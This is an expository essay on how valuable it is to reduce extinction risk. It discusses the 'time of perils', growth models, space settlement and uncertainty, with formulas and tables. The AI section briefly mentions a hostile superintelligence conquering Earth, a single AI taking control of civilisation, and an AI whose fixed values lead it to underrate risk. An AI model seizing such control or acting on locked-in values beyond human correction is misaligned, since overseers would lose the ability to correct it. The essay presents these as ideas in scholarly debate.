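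People who value their descendants' welfare as much as their own discount the future at a rate of roughly m + M − b, where m is the risk of individual death, M is the risk of extinction and b is the birth rate. If the family stays the same size, births balance deaths and only M is left. Having children therefore offsets the risk of individual death but not the risk of extinction. When people come to believe that extinction is more likely, they give less weight to the future, including the benefits of preventing extinction. Growiec and Prettner think this helps to explain why humanity spends too little on preventing catastrophes such as pandemics and extreme climate change.

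They conclude that the incentive to prevent extinction falls as the threat grows. In the Simple Model, this is true if the reduction in risk is absolute, or relative and permanent, but not if it is relative and lasts for one century. In that case, a greater threat makes the future less valuable, but the same effort also removes more risk, and the two effects cancel exactly. If some of the risk is exogenous, a greater anthropogenic threat strengthens the incentive to remove a given fraction of that threat this century.

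## Replies that risk will fall: the time of perils

In the Simple Model, every later century is as dangerous as this one. Many people who fear extinction instead believe we are in a time of perils, a limited period of high risk after which, if humanity survives, risk will fall to a low level. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined many civilisations inventing the means to destroy themselves, with some agreeing on limits and surviving while others die out. Ord sees our situation in a similar way.

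Ng came to hold a version of this view. In 1991, he had found no strong reason to expect a dangerous period followed by a safe one. By 2018, he thought that if we act responsibly for the next century or two, the yearly risk δ "can be kept small". He thought this would be especially true once people have settled in space, because humanity could then survive the end of life on Earth. Unlike Sagan and Ord, he believed the risk was already low.

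Ng was answering the argument that, since no other civilisation has visited us, perhaps nearly all of them die out at about our stage. He replied that, given the distances, few could have reached us during the lifespan of our species. This reply is weak because older civilisations could have set out long before humans existed. But the lack of visitors has other possible explanations, such as life rarely beginning at all.

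### How much a fall in risk is worth

Suppose the risk is r in each of N perilous centuries, counting this one, and then drops to a post-peril risk of q per century. Someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk, which raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Humanity must then get through the other N − 1 perilous centuries, and the chance of that is (1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup>. If S is the value of the safe future that follows, the better chance of reaching it is worth

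fr(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> × S

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad calls this the crucial factor. The Simple Model's formula gives S = v(1 − q)/q. The cut in risk also makes the remaining perilous centuries more likely to happen, but that adds less than fv.

The table shows the total value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when r is 20%. Thorstad calculated the first three rows, and the last one follows from the same formula.

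| Post-peril risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |
| One in a million | 16,000v | 8,192v | 2,684v | 288v | 0.5v |

(A sentence in Thorstad's preprint gives 160 centuries for two perilous centuries and a post-peril risk of 0.1%, but the preprint's own table has the correct figure of 16.)

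If the danger lasts 50 centuries, even a post-peril risk of one in a million hardly helps, because humanity has only about one chance in 70,000 of surviving that long. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

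If the time of perils is short, a higher risk can make the same relative cut more valuable. The factor r(1 − r)<sup>N−1</sup> rises with r until r equals 1/N, which is 50% for a peril of two centuries. With two perilous centuries, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth about eight times as much as removing a tenth of a 2% risk, if the post-peril risk is low. So pessimism and the astronomical value thesis can both be true. Thorstad accepts this, but he objects that pessimists have given too little reason to expect risk to fall. They think risk is high because new technologies are so destructive, and later technologies will probably be even more powerful.

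### Growing wisdom

Sagan and Ord both say humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom, so they expect greater wisdom to bring safety. Bostrom suggests that an optimist could expect prejudice to recede and people to get used to thinking about global risks. Ord adds that humanity as a whole can acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if the average person does not.

Thorstad replies that none of them explains how such gradual improvements could cut risk a hundredfold or more within a few centuries. He tests unity with a rough calculation. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone alive instead of only its own citizens, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so reducing risk would matter at most twenty times as much to it. A fall from 20% a century to 0.1% is a 200-fold reduction. He also doubts that voters would accept a government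 much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity is rough. Only China and India have as much as 5% of the world's population, so the factor would be higher for any other country. A government that cares twenty times as much about a danger may reduce it by more than a factor of twenty, or by less. States acting together might easily keep a ban that none of them would keep alone. Still, Thorstad is right that the appeal to wisdom lacks a mechanism, though economists have proposed one.

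### Richer societies and safety

Some economists think that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, applied the idea to existential risk. He suggested that we may have technologies that can destroy us but not yet be rich enough to want to spend much on safety.

In his model, society divides its workers and researchers between consumption goods, which raise the risk, and safety, which lowers it. As people grow richer, extra consumption adds less to their welfare and they have more to lose by dying, so they shift effort towards safety. Under favourable assumptions, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of lasting billions of years.

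Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he has several doubts. Most pessimists blame the danger mainly on new technology and only slightly on consumption. Safety research can also create risks, since a technology that deflects asteroids could steer them towards the Earth. Finally, the model assumes that society makes the best possible choices, but each country would prefer to let others pay for global safety.

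In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) rebuilt the model so that technology itself raises the risk. They believe this answers Thorstad's criticism of the earlier draft. In the model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up for safety. The planner can be quite impatient, so the model does not depend on unusual concern for distant generations.

The outcome depends on η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, as in the Ramsey equation. Humanity has a chance of never destroying itself only if η is above 1. Stern used 1, which makes an eventual catastrophe certain in this model. Ng thought happiness studies supported a figure well above 1, and the utility function in his simulation has an η of 2. His view therefore supports the hope that people will pay for safety as they get richer.

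In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main example, η is 1.5, and the risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity has roughly a 65% chance of never destroying itself. They chose some of these settings to make the illustration clear, so the 65% is not a forecast.

The risk in this example falls gradually, by about 0.4% a year in the long run, rather than suddenly as in Thorstad's formula. A gradual fall can be enough if it never stops. Suppose that Thorstad's risk of 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, starts falling now by 0.4% of its level each year. The risk would take more than a thousand years to fall a hundredfold, yet humanity would have a 57% chance of never destroying itself.

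Faster technological progress can shorten the dangerous period. If each level of technology carries a certain yearly risk, moving through the levels faster means spending less time at the risky ones. It also brings forward the wealth that pays for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner estimate that a sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped forever at today's level, the risk would stay constant, as in Ng's model, and humanity would eventually go extinct.

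This argument concerns technology as a whole, and speeding up a dangerous technology without its safeguards can still increase risk. Faster progress may also bring no extra safety if the danger comes from introducing each new technology, since humanity then takes the same risks sooner. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that total risk is typically lowest at a positive growth rate, which may well be high.

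The new model leaves two of Thorstad's doubts unanswered. It assumes that a society can always lower its risk by spending all its extra output on safety, which the asteroid example suggests may be false. It also assumes that one planner decides for the whole world. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), another paper by Growiec and Prettner, notes that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk altogether.

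### Settling space

If people live on many planets, a disaster on one of them need not kill everyone. Suppose each of eight settlements has an independent 20% risk of dying out per century. The chance that all eight die out in the same century is then about 1 in 400,000.

Thorstad doubts that the risks to different settlements are independent. An asteroid will not hit two planets at once, but he thinks a few colonists on Mars would hardly stop a hostile superintelligence able to conquer the Earth, and that terrorists who could kill everyone on Earth with a pathogen could probably send it to other planets too. If such a shared danger has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each century, the total risk per century can't fall below 1%, however many settlements there are. Thorstad grants that settlements light years apart might have years of warning, but he expects it to take many millennia to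 settle that far apart, which is too late to make the time of perils short.

The table gives some support to this objection about timing. At a risk of 20% per century, a peril lasting 50 centuries leaves almost nothing to gain. But if the peril lasts 20 centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million, the cut is still worth 288v. Safety that takes two thousand years to arrive can therefore matter a great deal if it is nearly complete.

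In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall accepts that removing only some risks, or suppressing risks only temporarily, is not enough. But he thinks it is not wildly unlikely that space settlement would give permanent protection.

Space settlement may also be necessary for the largest values in the table. Even if people stopped endangering themselves, they would still face natural risk, which Ord puts at about 1 in 10,000 per century. With two perilous centuries, that risk would limit the value of the cut to about 160v. To reach 16,000v, humanity would also need protection from natural disasters, and Thorstad agrees that living on several planets would help with those.

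### Artificial intelligence

Thorstad leaves out the argument that artificial intelligence will end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage every other risk. He says in a footnote that the question is too complex to settle in one paper. The omission is large because AI is the biggest risk in Ord's list and many people also expect it to make us safe.

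Rendall argues that a constant yearly rate misrepresents the danger from AI. We run the risk of nuclear war every year that the weapons exist, but we may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only once. If superintelligence is impossible, it will never kill us, and if we survive its arrival, the risk may not continue.

Ord puts the existential risk from AI this century at 1 in 10 and the total existential risk at 1 in 6. If the AI risk disappears after this century, the other risks stay constant, and every existential catastrophe means extinction, the risk in each later century is about 7%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 0.22v instead of 0.1v. So even if the danger from AI comes only once, the other risks must also fall before the value of reducing risk becomes astronomical.

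Rendall suggests that a benign superintelligence with a permanent advantage over all its competitors might remove those other risks, though he accepts that the odds may be against this. It is also a demanding condition, since a post-peril risk of one in a million per century would require the system's protection to last about 100 million years on average. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes one way this could fail. If an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that rising consumption increases the danger, the AI may underestimate the risk and never act to reduce it.

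Ng thought AI was unlikely to either destroy or protect us soon. In 2018, he judged that it was still far from being able to improve itself. That judgement is out of date, because by the end of 2026 AI systems were producing most of the code at the leading AI companies and doing part of the research behind their successors. He also suggested that if superintelligent beings capable of far greater welfare replaced us, we should perhaps count that as an advance. On that view, the future could have great value even after human extinction, whereas all the models here assign no value to a future without humans.

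### Uncertainty about the level of risk

Even if risk stays constant, we don't know how high it is. Rendall considers someone who finds Stern's rate of 0.1% a year and Ng's upper limit of 0.01% equally credible. To find humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years, this person should average the chances of survival at the two rates, 0.0045% and 36.79%, which gives about 18%. Nearly all of that comes from the low rate, because humanity would almost certainly die out within 10,000 years at the high rate. Averaging the rates themselves would give 0.055% a year and wrongly put the chance of survival at 0.4%.

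This uncertainty raises the value of an absolute reduction in one century's risk. Removing 0.1 percentage points of risk is worth about 0.01v at Stern's rate and 0.1v at Ng's. If the two rates are equally likely, the reduction's expected value is about 0.056v, compared with only 0.019v if the risk per century were the average of the two. A relative reduction of f is worth fv at either rate, so the uncertainty does not change its value.

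One reader of a report from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed a more extreme example, in which the risk per century is constant but unknown, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The chance of surviving n centuries is then 1/(n + 1). Each century humanity survives is evidence that the risk is low, so the estimated risk falls over time, and the expected length of the future is infinite. Yet removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth only a tenth of a century at every possible level of risk.

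So the value of a relative reduction in risk stays capped even when we are uncertain how high the constant risk is. In a time of perils it can exceed that cap, because a high risk now is followed by a long future. Even a small chance that we are in such a period can therefore greatly raise the expected value of the reduction.

### How probable the fall must be

Suppose someone gives 5% credence to a peril that lasts two centuries, after which risk falls to one in a million per century, and 95% to a constant risk of 20% per century. The first scenario contributes 5% of 16,000v, or 800v, to the expected value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, while the second contributes only about 0.1v. The two contributions would be about equal if the credence in the first scenario were 1 in 160,000.

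Rendall thinks we could reasonably assign a probability of 5% or 10% to something ensuring our long-term survival. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to assign a very high or very low probability to humanity lasting a billion years. When a reader asked why he had not chosen 0.5% or 50%, Rendall called his figure a subjective judgement, but was fairly confident that 0.5% was too low. A probability of 0.5% would still give 80v.

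*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes a similar case. It supposes a 10% chance that a state of almost no risk is possible at all, and a 10% chance that nothing else would kill us before we reached it. Together these reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of only 100, which matters little if the future might contain 10<sup>52</sup> happy people.

One reader of the essay objected that the argument now needs an extra premise, that the dangerous technology could also reduce all other risks to zero if people used it well. Those who do not believe in superintelligence will reject this premise. Another reader pointed out that in ordinary life, promised rewards often become less believable as they grow. The essay's answer is that the probability would have to fall as fast as the reward rises, and that any doubt about such a rule restores the enormous expected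 value. By that reasoning, almost any scheme with a tiny chance of a vast reward would outweigh a certain good. Rendall's argument avoids this problem because 5% is not a tiny probability.

Thorstad concludes that the arguments for a time of perils are inconclusive. This is a good reason not to assume that risk will fall, but it does not come close to justifying a credence as low as 1 in 160,000. How far risk falls matters just as much. Someone could reasonably give 5% credence to a large drop in risk and much less to a future in which humanity can expect to last 100 million years. If the post-peril risk is 0.1%, a 5% credence in a two-century peril adds only 0.8v.

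### Other paths the risk might take

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a Rethink Priorities report by Muñoz Morán, extends the Simple Model to twenty combinations of risk and value. It works in years instead of centuries, so it can represent short-lived measures. In one example, the risk is about 0.22% a year for a century and 0.01% a year after that, in a universe that lasts 10,000 years. Halving the risk for the next five years is then worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If the risk stayed at 0.22%, the same measure would be worth about two and a half years.

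He also calculated the value of a much smaller reduction, one ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The table converts some of his results into the equivalent time for a world like ours. "Quadratic growth" means each year's value rises with the square of the time elapsed.

| Path of risk | Reduction lasts 5 years, constant value | Reduction lasts 50 years, constant value | Reduction lasts 5 years, quadratic growth |
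|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| One time of perils | 3.2 days | 32 days | 182 years |
| Two dangerous periods | 2.7 days | 26 days | 147 years |
| Gradual decline | 4.6 hours | 1.8 days | 12 days |

In Muñoz Morán's model, a time of perils makes reducing extinction risk about 18 times more valuable if value stays constant over time, and thousands of times more valuable if it grows quadratically. Adding a second dangerous period removes less than a fifth of the value. A gradual decline in risk makes little difference because, with the settings he chose, it lengthens the expected future by only about 5%. He thinks few measures will lower risk for more than 50 years, partly because political and technological change weakens their effects.

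Some readers objected that Muñoz Morán had set the risk after the time of perils too high. He used 0.01% a year, the same as Ng's upper limit, and at that rate humanity would have almost no chance of lasting another million years. He replied that a much lower figure might be more realistic, but that he had no strong intuition about whether risk would rise or fall in the coming centuries.
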